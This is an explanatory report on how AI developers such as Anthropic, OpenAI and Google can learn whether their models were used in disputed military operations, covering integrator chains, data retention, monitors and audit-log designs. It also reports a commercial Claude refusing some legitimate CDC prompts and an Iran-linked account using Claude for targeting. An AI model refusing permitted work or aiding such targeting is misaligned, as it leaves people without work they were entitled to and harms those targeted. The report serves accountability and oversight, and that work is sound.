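# How AI developers learn that a model contributed to a contested operation, and what they owe when they do

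## Who stands between an AI developer and a military or police operation?

US intelligence and defence agencies have used large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, since 2024. They often don't buy a model directly from its developer. Instead, it comes inside another firm's software and runs on a third firm's servers, and the developer may not know what anyone asks it to do. After a strike hits a school, or a raid abroad starts an argument about international law, reporters ask the developer whether its model was involved, and the developer may not know.

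Attribution means establishing whether anyone used a model in an operation, what they used it for, and whether it changed the outcome. How much of this a developer can establish, and what it owes once it has an answer, depends a great deal on who stands between it and the people running the operation.

The developer, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, trains the model and supplies it. A cloud host rents out the computers the model runs on. An integrator builds and sells a product that uses the model. The end user is the military, intelligence or police body that runs the operation. One company can fill several of these roles, as Google does when it hosts its own models.

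### Following Claude down the chain

Anthropic's model Claude is an unusually well-documented case, because Anthropic sued the Pentagon in 2026 and a good deal of the arrangement came out in court. (The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense, which has gone by the name Department of War since an executive order of September 2025.)

In November 2024 Palantir, a data-analysis company that sells mainly to governments and armed forces, announced that it would work with Anthropic and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, to offer Claude to US intelligence and defence agencies. Anthropic supplied the model, and Amazon supplied the cloud and a service for running models on it. Palantir supplied its AI Platform (AIP), the software that connects a language model to a customer's own data, and the secure environment that housed the system. That environment was accredited at Impact Level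 6, the Pentagon's security grade for cloud systems that hold secret information.

Few companies have that accreditation, which largely explains why the chain exists. Axios, in *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024), noted that firms selling software for high-security government work need it in one form or another. A developer can earn its own or rely on a partner's, and Anthropic did some of both. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the August ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit, the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in June 2025 the government authorised Claude for Impact Levels 4 and 5. Those levels do not cover classified information.

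In the classified setting, Anthropic dealt with Palantir, and Palantir dealt with the government. Palantir's main military product is Maven Smart System, which gathers intelligence and targeting data on one screen. By May 2025 the ceiling on the company's Maven contract had passed $1 billion, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. The U.S. Army announced a separate agreement for Palantir's commercial products, worth up to $10 billion over as many as ten years, and other Pentagon agencies may buy under it.

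The product goes from the agency to the units. The Joint Staff, the combatant commands (the headquarters that run US operations in a given region) and NATO allies all use Maven. CSIS put the number of users at more than 20,000 in May 2025. Extrapolating from Palantir's claim that the figure doubles every six months, it estimated roughly 80,000 a year later. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Corps partners with Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2025) describes a licence that gives every marine access, down to tactical units in the field. Marines use Maven under a contract between the Marine Corps and Palantir, to which Anthropic is not a party.

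The parties did not dispute before the District Court that Anthropic's role in deployment ends when it hands the model to the Pentagon or its main contractor. The cloud provider and the Pentagon test each new version and decide whether to approve it. Anthropic answers their questions but does not supervise the tests.

Claude also reached the government by other routes. In April 2025 Palantir announced that Anthropic would run its own Claude application inside Palantir's accredited environment, at Impact Level 5. In August 2025 Anthropic reached an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the federal government, to deliver its Claude Gov models to the civilian executive branch, Congress and the courts. Federal contractors also sell products to the government that contain Claude or were made with its help. A complete list of military products that contain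 Claude would leave out software that Claude only helped to write.

### The awards of July 2025

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO, 2025). A ceiling is the most the government may spend, so the companies may have earned much less than the combined $800 million.

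Anthropic described its award as a two-year "prototype other transaction agreement", a type of deal the Pentagon can make outside its ordinary procurement rules. The company would work directly with the Pentagon under the agreement to find uses for its models and build prototypes adapted to military data.

This gave Anthropic a direct contract with the Pentagon, but the route through intermediaries stayed open. In the same announcement, CDAO said commands and staffs were also getting language models through an Army workspace that runs on a product called Ask Sage, through the Pentagon's data platform Advana, and through Maven. A developer could therefore contract directly with the Pentagon for prototypes while supplying the department's live operations indirectly. When someone tries to trace a particular use, the party that owes the developer an answer depends on which route the model took.

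### What the model does inside the product

Project Maven began in 2017 as an effort to bring AI to US forces. Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over. For years the AI in Maven was mostly computer vision models that draw boxes around possible targets in drone and satellite footage. Other software in Maven then proposes aircraft or weapons that could strike a target and ranks them by distance, fuel and time.

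Language models came later. They let an analyst type a question in plain English and get an answer drawn from reports and databases. They can also summarise uploaded documents, look for patterns across thousands of computer-vision detections, and suggest courses of action. CSIS bases this account partly on unpublished Palantir documents and partly on interviews in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. In the book, an anonymous official credits language models with a fivefold gain in targeting speed on top of the tenfold gain from computer vision. Nobody has published how the official arrived at those numbers.

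Accounts differ on how close this comes to choosing targets, partly because people mean different things by the phrase. Scientific American described Claude as a tool that summarises information and "can't pull a trigger". McNamee, relaying Washington Post reporting from March 2026, wrote that Maven, with Claude embedded in it, was producing real-time targeting and target prioritisation for the campaign in Iran. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, denies that AI picks the targets, but he also says that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Both statements can be true, because a person may approve every target and still depend heavily on the software that sorted, ranked and described them.

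Evidence that Maven was used in an operation does not establish that Claude was used. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, but that figure alone does not show whether Claude contributed to any of those strikes, or how.

### Three terms from the contracts

A usage policy is the developer's contractual list of permitted and forbidden uses. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon's suppliers was looser than the one for its ordinary customers. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It was the Pentagon's platform partners, the companies between it and Anthropic, that agreed to the policy. The District Court called the policy "a purely contractual limit" because Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it.

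A flow-down clause is a term that a contractor must repeat in its own contracts with the companies below it. In government purchasing, these clauses pass the government's conditions down through the integrator towards the developer. In March 2026, for example, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered that all current and future contracts with defence companies include a ban on Anthropic's products. A developer's usage policy has to pass the other way, up to the buyer, so the integrator is subject to both sets of terms, which can conflict. The two conflicted over "any lawful use", a contract term that lets the government use a model for every purpose the law allows, with no further limits from the developer. The Pentagon asked Anthropic for this term in autumn 2025, on behalf of itself, its contractors and its subcontractors. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every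 Pentagon contract for AI services include it.

Militaries have good reason to keep secret material on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside. As a result, a developer cannot monitor a model there or switch it off the way it can for a customer on the public internet.

### Contested operations and what a developer might owe

A contested operation is a military, intelligence or police operation whose lawfulness or legitimacy is publicly disputed. Examples include the 2026 US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, and the January 2026 raid in which US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. Intelligence work can be contested even when it is lawful and involves no violence. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), pointed to the government's practice of buying detailed records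 of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Current law permits this, but members of Congress from both parties object to it.

When a developer hears that its model may have contributed to a contested operation, people argue that it has up to three duties: to investigate, to disclose what it finds, and to suspend or end supply. The intermediaries between the developer and the operation make each duty harder to carry out.

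To investigate, a developer would want usage records such as prompts, outputs, timestamps and bills. Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts or the risk score that Claude Gov logs for each one. It would have to ask Palantir or the Pentagon, and neither has an obvious reason to help.

Much of what a developer could learn about a classified operation would come from people with security clearances, who commit a crime if they pass it on to anyone not authorized to have it. A few cleared employees might know whether the company's model contributed, but the company would be unable to tell the public, the victims or most of its own staff.

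Suspending supply is the simplest of the three for an ordinary cloud customer. On the Pentagon's systems, though, Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model once someone has deployed it. The Pentagon had justified blacklisting the company partly by the fear that it might disable Claude during an operation, but the Pentagon's lawyers later backed away from that claim. A developer can still withhold the next version or end its contract with the integrator, but either step affects every user of the product, including the many with no connection to the disputed operation.

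Some people think an elected government answers for its military operations and its suppliers do not. Hegseth, for example, accused Anthropic of wanting a veto over the military's operational decisions. Anthropic accepts part of this view. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. The company fought for limits on kinds of use, agreed in advance. Its usage policy does not settle whether a company that takes this position still owes anything after a particular operation goes wrong.

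### How things stand in late 2026

Until early 2026, Claude was the only AI model authorised for classified settings, according to Fortune (2026). That ended with the dispute over "any lawful use". On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would label the company a supply chain risk. The District Court ruled in August that these measures were unlawful retaliation, but a month later a federal appeals court ruled for the government (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). In September, Under Secretary Emil Michael said that about 90% of the Pentagon's classified work had already moved off Claude, and that Maven had moved months earlier (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). Sankar said in October that the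 replacement was complete.

Other developers have stepped in to supply the War Department's classified networks. The department's press release of 1 May 2026, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, names SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle as suppliers for "lawful operational use". *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push* (Curry, 2026) describes the terms as "any lawful use" and separates Amazon and Microsoft, which supply the computers, from the companies that supply the models to run on them.

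The new chains differ from the old one. OpenAI writes in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it accepted "all lawful purposes" wording but supplies its models only through the cloud, runs its own safety systems on them, and has engineers with clearances working alongside the government. If the arrangement works as described, OpenAI is much closer to the end user than Anthropic ever was.

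In another respect the distance has grown. Sankar told CBS that the Pentagon now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement. The people who build applications on the system choose among them. When the model was Claude, a reporter asking about a strike in which Maven had played a part knew which developer to call, but now someone first has to establish whose model was used.

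## What can a developer see once its model runs on someone else's system?

A developer may not be able to find out what its model did inside a product, even when everyone agrees the model was there, because the records are often on someone else's computer. Its access to them depends mainly on the deployment route, meaning whose computers run the model and who manages them.

The table lists the routes in order of how much the developer can see, from most to least. It covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon and Google, and other companies' terms differ. On any of these routes, the customer can keep its own copy of its prompts and the model's responses, so records may exist even where the developer has none.

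| Route | Prompts and outputs | Volumes and bills | Safety flags | Support requests | Who can switch the model off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service (Anthropic's API) | Developer, usually up to 30 days; flagged text up to 2 years | Developer | Developer; scores up to 7 years | Developer; feedback 5 years | Developer |
| Cloud marketplace (Claude on Amazon Bedrock) | Host, up to 30 days for the newest models; the host stores nothing for older ones | Host; the developer's share of the detail is not public | Host | Host | Host |
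| Integrator's platform | Integrator or the host beneath it; period depends on their contracts | Integrator knows each customer's use; developer sees a total at most | Depends on where the model runs | Integrator first | Integrator; developer only by cutting off the integrator |
| Classified cloud (Claude Gov) | Government side; period not public | Not public | Government side; Anthropic cannot read them | Developer answers what the Pentagon sends it | Government side |
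| Classified cloud (OpenAI) | Not public | Not public | OpenAI runs the classifiers; who reads the flags is not public | OpenAI engineers on site | OpenAI can end the contract; a remote shut-off is not public |
| Air-gapped network (Google's version) | Customer | Computed inside the network | Customer | Customer chooses what to report, apart from security breaches | Customer; Google has a contractual right to suspend |
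| Downloadable weights | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model | None, unless the operator adds a monitor | None | Whoever runs the model |

### The developer's own service

Anthropic has the fullest records when a customer sends prompts directly to its servers. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* states that the company normally deletes prompts and outputs within 30 days. If its automated classifiers flag a conversation as a breach of the usage policy, it keeps the text for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. It keeps feedback, including bug reports, for five years.

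Some customers negotiate zero data retention, so Anthropic doesn't store their prompts. Since June 2026 the company has not offered this by default for its strongest models. Its reason, given in *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, is that some misuse shows up only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt hoping that one gets through, and each request in a spying campaign can look harmless on its own.

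By default, no Anthropic employee can open a stored conversation. A small group of approved reviewers can do so in certain cases, for example when an automated system flags the text, and a log they cannot alter records each access.

The 30-day limit is a serious problem for a contested operation, because if an argument about a raid starts six weeks afterwards, Anthropic has already deleted the ordinary prompts. The text it still has is mostly what its classifiers flagged as breaking the rules, which probably wouldn't include an analyst's request to summarise reports about a building. Under Anthropic's *Covered Models*, though, the company can keep data for longer when it is part of a safety investigation, so a developer that opens an investigation in the first month could save records it would otherwise lose.

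### Cloud marketplaces

Many companies use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that runs other developers' models, and Amazon holds their prompts. That changed for a short time in 2026. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers who wanted the new model had to let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which would store them for 30 days and could have people review them. For every earlier model, the data had stayed inside AWS.

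Traffic from the Claude Fable models now stays inside AWS again. According to AWS's *Data retention*, Amazon keeps it for up to 30 days, carries out the human review that Anthropic requires, and shares none of the content with Anthropic. For an older model such as Claude Opus 4.8, Amazon stores nothing. For OpenAI's models on Bedrock, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* provides for storing only the traffic that classifiers flag. If AWS suspects a breach, it can ask the customer for an explanation and suspend a customer that doesn't answer. The developer can't check for itself, because model providers have no access to the AWS accounts in which their models run (AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*).

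Microsoft's cloud, Azure, has a similar split. Microsoft's own staff may analyse prompts for abuse, though large customers can apply to change this monitoring. An older version of the same documentation, *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service*, told customers that their prompts and outputs "are NOT available to OpenAI".

AWS customers can also buy Claude through a separate product called Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic handles the retained data itself. A reporter who learns that an agency "used Claude on Amazon" therefore still doesn't know whether Amazon or Anthropic has the prompts.

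These rules cover text but not billing totals. AWS has to measure each customer's use to charge for it, and the developer needs some kind of total to be paid. The contract between AWS and the developer determines how finely that total is broken down by customer and by day.

### Inside an integrator's product

When the developer's customer is another software company, the developer may not know who the end users are. Cognition, which sells AI software engineers, welcomed new privacy controls from Anthropic because they meant its customers' data and identities "never leave our side". Anthropic also lets some products built on Claude offer zero data retention to their own business customers, which a bank or law firm might reasonably want. If an integrator had the same terms for a product it sold to a police force, the developer would have neither the prompts and outputs nor the name of the force.

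The integrator knows which unit logged in, what the task was and which model answered. The developer sees at most the traffic that comes from the integrator.

Some information still reaches the developer, usually when something breaks. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described a 2025 incident at the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Once Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with outside partners and the government to fix it. A developer can learn something about what its customers are asking for from complaints about refusals. But analysts don't complain when the model does what they want, so complaints are least useful for learning about operations that went as the military planned.

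### What the court found about Claude Gov

The court's order of 27 August 2026 contains the most detailed public account of a developer's position inside a classified system. Anthropic's commercial Claude has three layers of protection: training that shapes the model's behavior, software that monitors traffic and can sometimes intervene, and a usage policy that customers agree to.

On Claude Gov, the software layer consists only of a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. The monitor can't block anything or change what the model does, and Anthropic can't read the scores or the prompts. The usage policy still applies, but Anthropic can enforce it only as a contract.

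The deployed model also doesn't learn or drift as people use it, and Anthropic can't patch it like ordinary software. To change anything, Anthropic has to train a replacement and submit it for testing, and can't shut down the old model in the meantime.

These findings rest largely on a declaration by Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy. Anthropic had a strong interest in proving that it could neither see nor interfere with how its model was used, because the Pentagon was calling it a potential saboteur. But the Pentagon had just as strong an interest in proving the opposite, and it did not rebut him. It even used his description of the testing in its own argument. Under Secretary Emil Michael raised the fear that the model could be shut off mid-operation in a declaration of 17 March, but his next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from new versions. This makes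 the technical account fairly solid, more so than most company statements about classified work.

In April, Anthropic told a federal appeals court in Washington that it could not manipulate Claude on classified networks, Newsday reported. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether US forces had used his company's tools in the strike on an Iranian school on the first day of the war, he said he didn't know, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

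Someone on the government's side of the network, either the Pentagon or one of its contractors, can presumably read the risk scores. If they kept the scores, an investigator could use them to find the prompts that the software rated most worrying. Anthropic would have to ask for the scores.

### What OpenAI's engineers can and cannot see

OpenAI presented its deal with the Pentagon, published on 28 February 2026, as an answer to this problem. It argued that other developers had come to rely mainly on usage policies, which is close to what the court later found about Claude Gov. Under the deal, the model runs in the cloud, not on devices in the field, and OpenAI decides what goes into its "safety stack", the filters and monitors around the model. The stack includes classifiers that OpenAI can update and expects to use to verify independently that nobody crosses its three red lines: mass domestic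 surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions.

OpenAI promised that cleared safety and alignment researchers, as well as its cleared engineers, would be "in the loop". The contract, which The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit, allows the company's engineers to work at combatant commands and at headquarters within a theatre of war.

None of this establishes what the engineers can read. An engineer at a combatant command would see the tasks people bring to them and might well see the prompts and outputs involved, but being in the building wouldn't let them see what thousands of other users typed. The researchers in the loop might see the conversations classifiers flag, or only counts of flags, or samples the Pentagon has picked. OpenAI's account doesn't include these details, and the government blacked out the whole section of the contract on system oversight.

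The rest of the public evidence is also thin. In early March, The Intercept (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had released only snippets of the contract, so the company's claims were impossible to check. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI would enforce its red lines partly through technical systems it "plans to build", so at least some of the safety layer didn't exist on the day of the announcement. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the layer "safety theater", but this is weak evidence because he was writing about a rival that had just taken his company's place at the Pentagon.

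OpenAI and Anthropic had opposite incentives when they described their access. Anthropic needed a court to believe that it couldn't reach its model, while OpenAI needed its critics to believe that it could reach its own. OpenAI made its claim in a blog post, but Anthropic made its claim in front of an opponent with strong reason to contradict it.

Even if OpenAI's system works exactly as the company describes, it would be poorly suited to attribution. The classifiers are designed to detect breaches of the red lines, and most contested operations don't need to breach any. If an analyst asks for a summary of reports about a compound, and a person later approves a strike on it that kills civilians, the prompt should not trigger a classifier for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Finding that prompt afterwards would require a stored log and permission to search it.

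### Air-gapped networks and downloadable weights

Google sells a version of its cloud that its datasheet describes as "built to remain disconnected in perpetuity" (Google). Google's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped* lists this version as authorised for secret information at Impact Level 6.

Google keeps little control under its terms for this product. Unless Google operates the installation for the customer, the customer downloads each new release and has 30 days to install it. Google may "immediately suspend or terminate" use of its models if the customer breaks the security rules, but it cannot reach a disconnected machine, so where the customer runs the installation, Google can only demand that the customer stop. The terms call for access logs to protect the model from theft. These would record who accessed the model's files, but not the questions that analysts asked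 it. If the customer retrains a Google model on its own data, Google may not access the new version without permission, so it couldn't later test how that version behaves.

Billing also happens inside the network, and the figures don't appear in the console that Google's ordinary cloud customers use (Google). Google charges by consumption and capacity, so some total presumably has to leave the network for invoicing.

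On air-gapped classified networks, Google can't see the queries, the outputs, or the decisions that people make with them, The Next Web explained. In April 2026, Google employees wrote to the company about this problem and concluded that the only safe course was to refuse all classified work. Google went ahead with contract wording about what its models "should not be used for".

Once someone copies an open-weight model such as OpenAI's gpt-oss onto their own hardware, the developer has no invoice, no account to inspect and no way to switch the model off. A cloud host doesn't necessarily keep the usage records that the developer lacks. When customers run gpt-oss on Bedrock, AWS exempts it from the abuse-detection storage that applies to OpenAI's other models. Since the Pentagon now uses open-weight models too, some contested operations may involve a model whose developer has no records of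 its use at all.

### Learning about use without reading it

Armies won't share their prompts with a software company, for good reasons. Four other kinds of record could help a developer learn how its model was used, but they differ a good deal in how easily the developer could get them from an air-gapped system.

A developer can use software to summarize each stored conversation, group similar summaries, and report only the groups that cover many users. Staff can then learn that, for example, a tenth of the traffic is translation, but they don't see any prompts.

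Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the design of a related commercial product. The customer keeps the logs in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys, and Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of that traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to build cyber weapons or the use of stolen passwords. The flags go to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to look at anything. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026, and OpenAI had announced a similar policy in August (The Stack).

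This design works well for a bank that worries about a thief using its account, but much worse when the customer's own conduct is in dispute, because only the customer gets the alert. Summaries leave out small groups to protect privacy, so they would probably omit the prompts behind a single raid.

Either method could run on an air-gapped network if the developer packaged the software and the customer installed it. Claude Gov's monitor already does something similar by scoring prompts inside the classified system. The results would stay on the customer's network until the customer agreed to release them.

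**Volumes and bills.** Records of how many requests each account made, and when, don't include the content of those requests, but they can show that use of a model jumped on the night of a strike. They are also the records a company is most likely to have already. Microsoft, for example, worked from its own business records when it reviewed the Israeli military's use of its cloud in 2025. A monthly total is nearly useless because it can't separate one operation from routine office work. An air-gapped system could export daily counts without exposing any prompts, but a military might refuse even that, because a jump in activity can reveal an upcoming operation.

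With **signed logs**, the system writes an entry for each use and computes a short fingerprint, called a hash, from that entry and the previous fingerprint. For the nth entry eₙ, the fingerprint is hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ), where H is the hash function. Changing an old entry therefore changes every fingerprint after it. The machine also signs the fingerprints with a secret key, which shows where they came from.

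An outside party, such as an auditor or a court, needs to hold only the latest fingerprint, which is a few dozen characters long and reveals nothing practical about the prompts. If a dispute arises, someone with the right clearance can recompute the chain from the full log and see whether anyone has edited it. This method suits an air-gapped network better than the others because someone can carry a fingerprint out by hand once a day while the log stays inside.

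A signed log proves that nobody changed the record afterwards, but not that the record was complete. If an operator turns logging off for an hour, or runs a second copy of the model without it, the log's signatures remain valid even though that activity is missing. An auditor could make such gaps harder to hide by comparing the log with separate measurements of how much computing the machines did.

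An AI agent is a model that takes actions, such as searching a database or sending an order to another program, without a person directing each step. An identifier is a label attached to each action that records which model took it, which version, and on whose behalf. An investigator can then start from a result, such as an entry in a target list, and trace it back to the model that produced it. In a product like Maven, where application builders choose among several developers' models, the identifier would show which developer's model was involved.

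Identifiers don't need an outside connection, so they would work on an air-gapped network as long as the integrator built them into its software. They work less well with downloadable weights, because whoever runs the model can remove them. They also identify the model only to people who can read the records, so a developer outside the network would learn nothing unless the end user agreed to tell it, ideally in a contract signed before the operation.

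## How have developers found out that their models were used in disputed operations?

News that a model was used in a disputed operation has come from reporters, a whistleblower, outside researchers and developers' own monitoring of the accounts they host. No army or agency is publicly known to have told a developer about such a use. In most of these cases, only the date when the public learned is certain. The company may have known earlier, as some of Google's staff did.

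### Reporters

In February 2025, the Associated Press reported that Israel's military was using OpenAI's models, bought through Microsoft's Azure cloud, during the wars in Gaza and Lebanon (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025, *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*). The reporters used internal company data and documents, and interviews with Israeli officials and company employees.

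In March 2024, the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI artificial intelligence reached nearly 200 times its level just before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Use before the war may have been close to zero, so the ratio doesn't show the absolute scale. The data didn't show which OpenAI models the military used. An Israeli intelligence officer said the military used Azure to transcribe, translate and search intercepted calls and messages, and could then check the results against its own targeting systems. This is good evidence that the military used OpenAI's models and that use surged in wartime, but it doesn't establish what the models contributed to any strike.

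OpenAI replied that it had no partnership with Israel's military, which did not address the report's claims about use. Microsoft declined to comment. Three months later, according to Biesecker, Burke and Mednick (2025), Microsoft acknowledged selling AI and cloud services to the military during the war, but said it had found no evidence that anyone had used them to target or harm people in Gaza. Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli unit that September, after a different newspaper's investigation into an archive of intercepted phone calls.

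News of Claude's role in the Iran campaign came out much faster. Within days of the first US strikes on 28 February 2026, people familiar with the matter confirmed to The Wall Street Journal that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battle scenarios (*U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban*, 2026). Central Command declined to comment on the systems it was using.

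Anthropic did not respond to The National (2026). Oninvest's *Anthropic's AI played a key role in U.S. strikes on Iran* reports that the company also declined to comment to The Washington Post. In June, Amodei told Bloomberg that he didn't know what part Claude had in the Minab school strike, and that the use had not broken Anthropic's policies because a human makes the final decision (Manson and Chang, *Anthropic CEO Doesn’t Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike*, 2026).

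### A whistleblower at Google

In July 2024 someone with an Israel Defense Forces (IDF) email address asked Google's cloud support staff for help because Google's model Gemini sometimes failed to pick out drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers in aerial footage. The staff made suggestions and ran tests, and after several messages the customer told them the problem had resolved itself.

The Washington Post made this public on 1 February 2026 in *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges*. In August 2025, a former Google employee had filed a complaint, with internal documents attached, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. The name on the support request matched a listed employee of CloudEx, an Israeli technology firm. The former employee alleges that CloudEx is an IDF contractor and that the footage related to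 Gaza, but gave no specific evidence for the Gaza link.

Google doesn't dispute that the exchange took place, but says its staff gave ordinary help-desk information and that the account spent less than a couple of hundred dollars a month on AI, too little for any "meaningful" use. The Post noted that a related Google service for tracking objects in video is free for the first 1,000 minutes and costs 15 cents a minute after that. At those rates, $200 would cover about 39 hours of footage. Gemini's prices may differ, so this is only a rough guide, but 39 hours would be plenty for a trial and might be enough for a single operation. Low spending therefore rules out heavy use, but the account could still have used AI in a way that mattered.

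The former employee complained to a financial regulator because Google had repeated its ethical principles in filings to investors. Those principles ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms, so the complaint accuses Google of misleading investors. Google removed both pledges in February 2025, so anyone who reported the same kind of help today would have a weaker case.

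### Researchers reading Chinese journals

Meta's Llama models are open-weight, so Meta has no user accounts to monitor. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, Reuters, 1 November 2024) reported that six Chinese researchers had built an intelligence tool called ChatBIT on Llama. Some of them worked for the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body.

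The researchers had published their work and named the model. The same day, the Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute, published *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024), which drew on a wider set of Chinese papers. For example, researchers at a state aircraft maker had used Llama 2 to plan radar jamming in simulations, and others had studied Llama for police work in the city of Yueqing.

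These papers describe research, and Reuters couldn't establish whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service. The ChatBIT paper's date and base model are also a little uncertain. Reuters dates the paper to June 2024, while Cheung cites what appears to be the same paper as a March 2024 publication. Both call the base model Llama 2 but date it to early 2023, when Meta released the original Llama.

Meta's terms banned military use, and its public policy director told Reuters that any use by the Chinese army was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Cheung called such terms "paper tigers", because Meta has no practical way to enforce them against a foreign army that already has the model. Joelle Pineau, a Meta research executive, doubted that ChatBIT was significant, because its makers had added only 100,000 military dialogue records.

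Days later Meta announced that it was making Llama available to US defence and national security agencies and their contractors (Clegg, *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, 2024). Gizmodo presented this as Meta's response to the Chinese story. Such plans probably take more than a few days to make, so the story may have affected the timing more than the decision. The change put no new limit on Chinese researchers.

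### Monitoring by the developer

Anthropic can look for misuse on its own service. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, some of which involved state surveillance. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence told Axios, for *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), that individual government employees or contractors could now automate work that used to take teams of analysts.

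The user of one account, which Anthropic linked to Iran, used Claude to prepare targeting recommendations against US naval forces. The user compiled "targeting handbooks" from public sources, including ship and aircraft transponder identifiers and the names of US personnel in photo captions, and had Claude help write software to track naval positions (IANS, *Iran‑linked operators used Claude AI to target US naval bases*, 2026). Anthropic banned the account, built new detection tools and shared what it knew with government authorities, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*.

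Even with this much detail, Anthropic could not tell whether Iran had used the material in any particular military operation. Central Command's operation was public knowledge, but Anthropic couldn't see the prompts, so it could say less about how its own government had used Claude than about how an Iranian user had.

Anthropic can monitor accounts this way only where it hosts the model itself.

| Case and channel | Date of use | Date the public learned | Lag | What the developer said | What changed |
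|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models on Azure, Israeli military (press) | From October 2023, with a peak in March 2024 | February 2025 | 11 months from the peak, 16 from the start of the war | OpenAI: no partnership with Israel's military | Microsoft acknowledged its sales in May 2025; no known change at OpenAI |
| Claude at US Central Command (press) | From 28 February 2026 | Within days | Days | No comment at first; in June, that it did not know exactly how its models were used | Nothing known; Trump had already ordered agencies to stop using Claude |
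| Gemini and drone footage (whistleblower) | July 2024 | 1 February 2026 | About 18 months | Google: routine help for a tiny account | Nothing known |
| Llama in Chinese military research (outside researchers) | Paper dated March or June 2024 | 1 November 2024 | 5 to 8 months | Meta: unauthorised use | Meta opened Llama to US defence agencies; no effect on the Chinese work |
| Iran-linked Claude account (developer's monitoring) | Anthropic stopped it between December 2025 and August 2026 | 10 September 2026 | Up to about nine months after Anthropic stopped it | Anthropic described the misuse itself | Account banned, authorities informed, new detection tools |

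Discovery clearly stopped the use in only one case, the account that Anthropic found on its own. In the other cases, the developer commented on a use that it couldn't end, didn't want to end, or considered harmless.

### Why reporters reached the models that intermediaries supplied

Reporters revealed the use of the model in both cases where another company, Microsoft in one and Palantir in the other, stood between the developer and the military. People at those companies and in the armed forces knew about it, and some were willing to talk. OpenAI's own employees may not have known. Academic researchers need published papers to find such uses, and a military unit using a model in a live operation has little reason to publish one.

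A whistleblower inside an intermediary could also reveal that a model was used. The Associated Press interviewed company employees, so a press investigation and a whistleblower report may differ mainly in whether the insider goes to a reporter or a regulator.

This pattern is based on a handful of cases, all of which became public. Developers may have learned of others privately and kept quiet, and there may be many more that nobody outside the military knows about.

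The quick reporting on Iran is probably unusual too. The war was front-page news, and the White House had just fallen out with Anthropic in public, so reporters were already asking about Claude. Another AI story from the same war took months to come out. In September 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, CNN) described an intelligence report, circulated that spring, that wrongly identified a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military had begun planning a response.

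A lag of months makes any later investigation harder, because by then the prompts may be gone.

### Why official notice is rare

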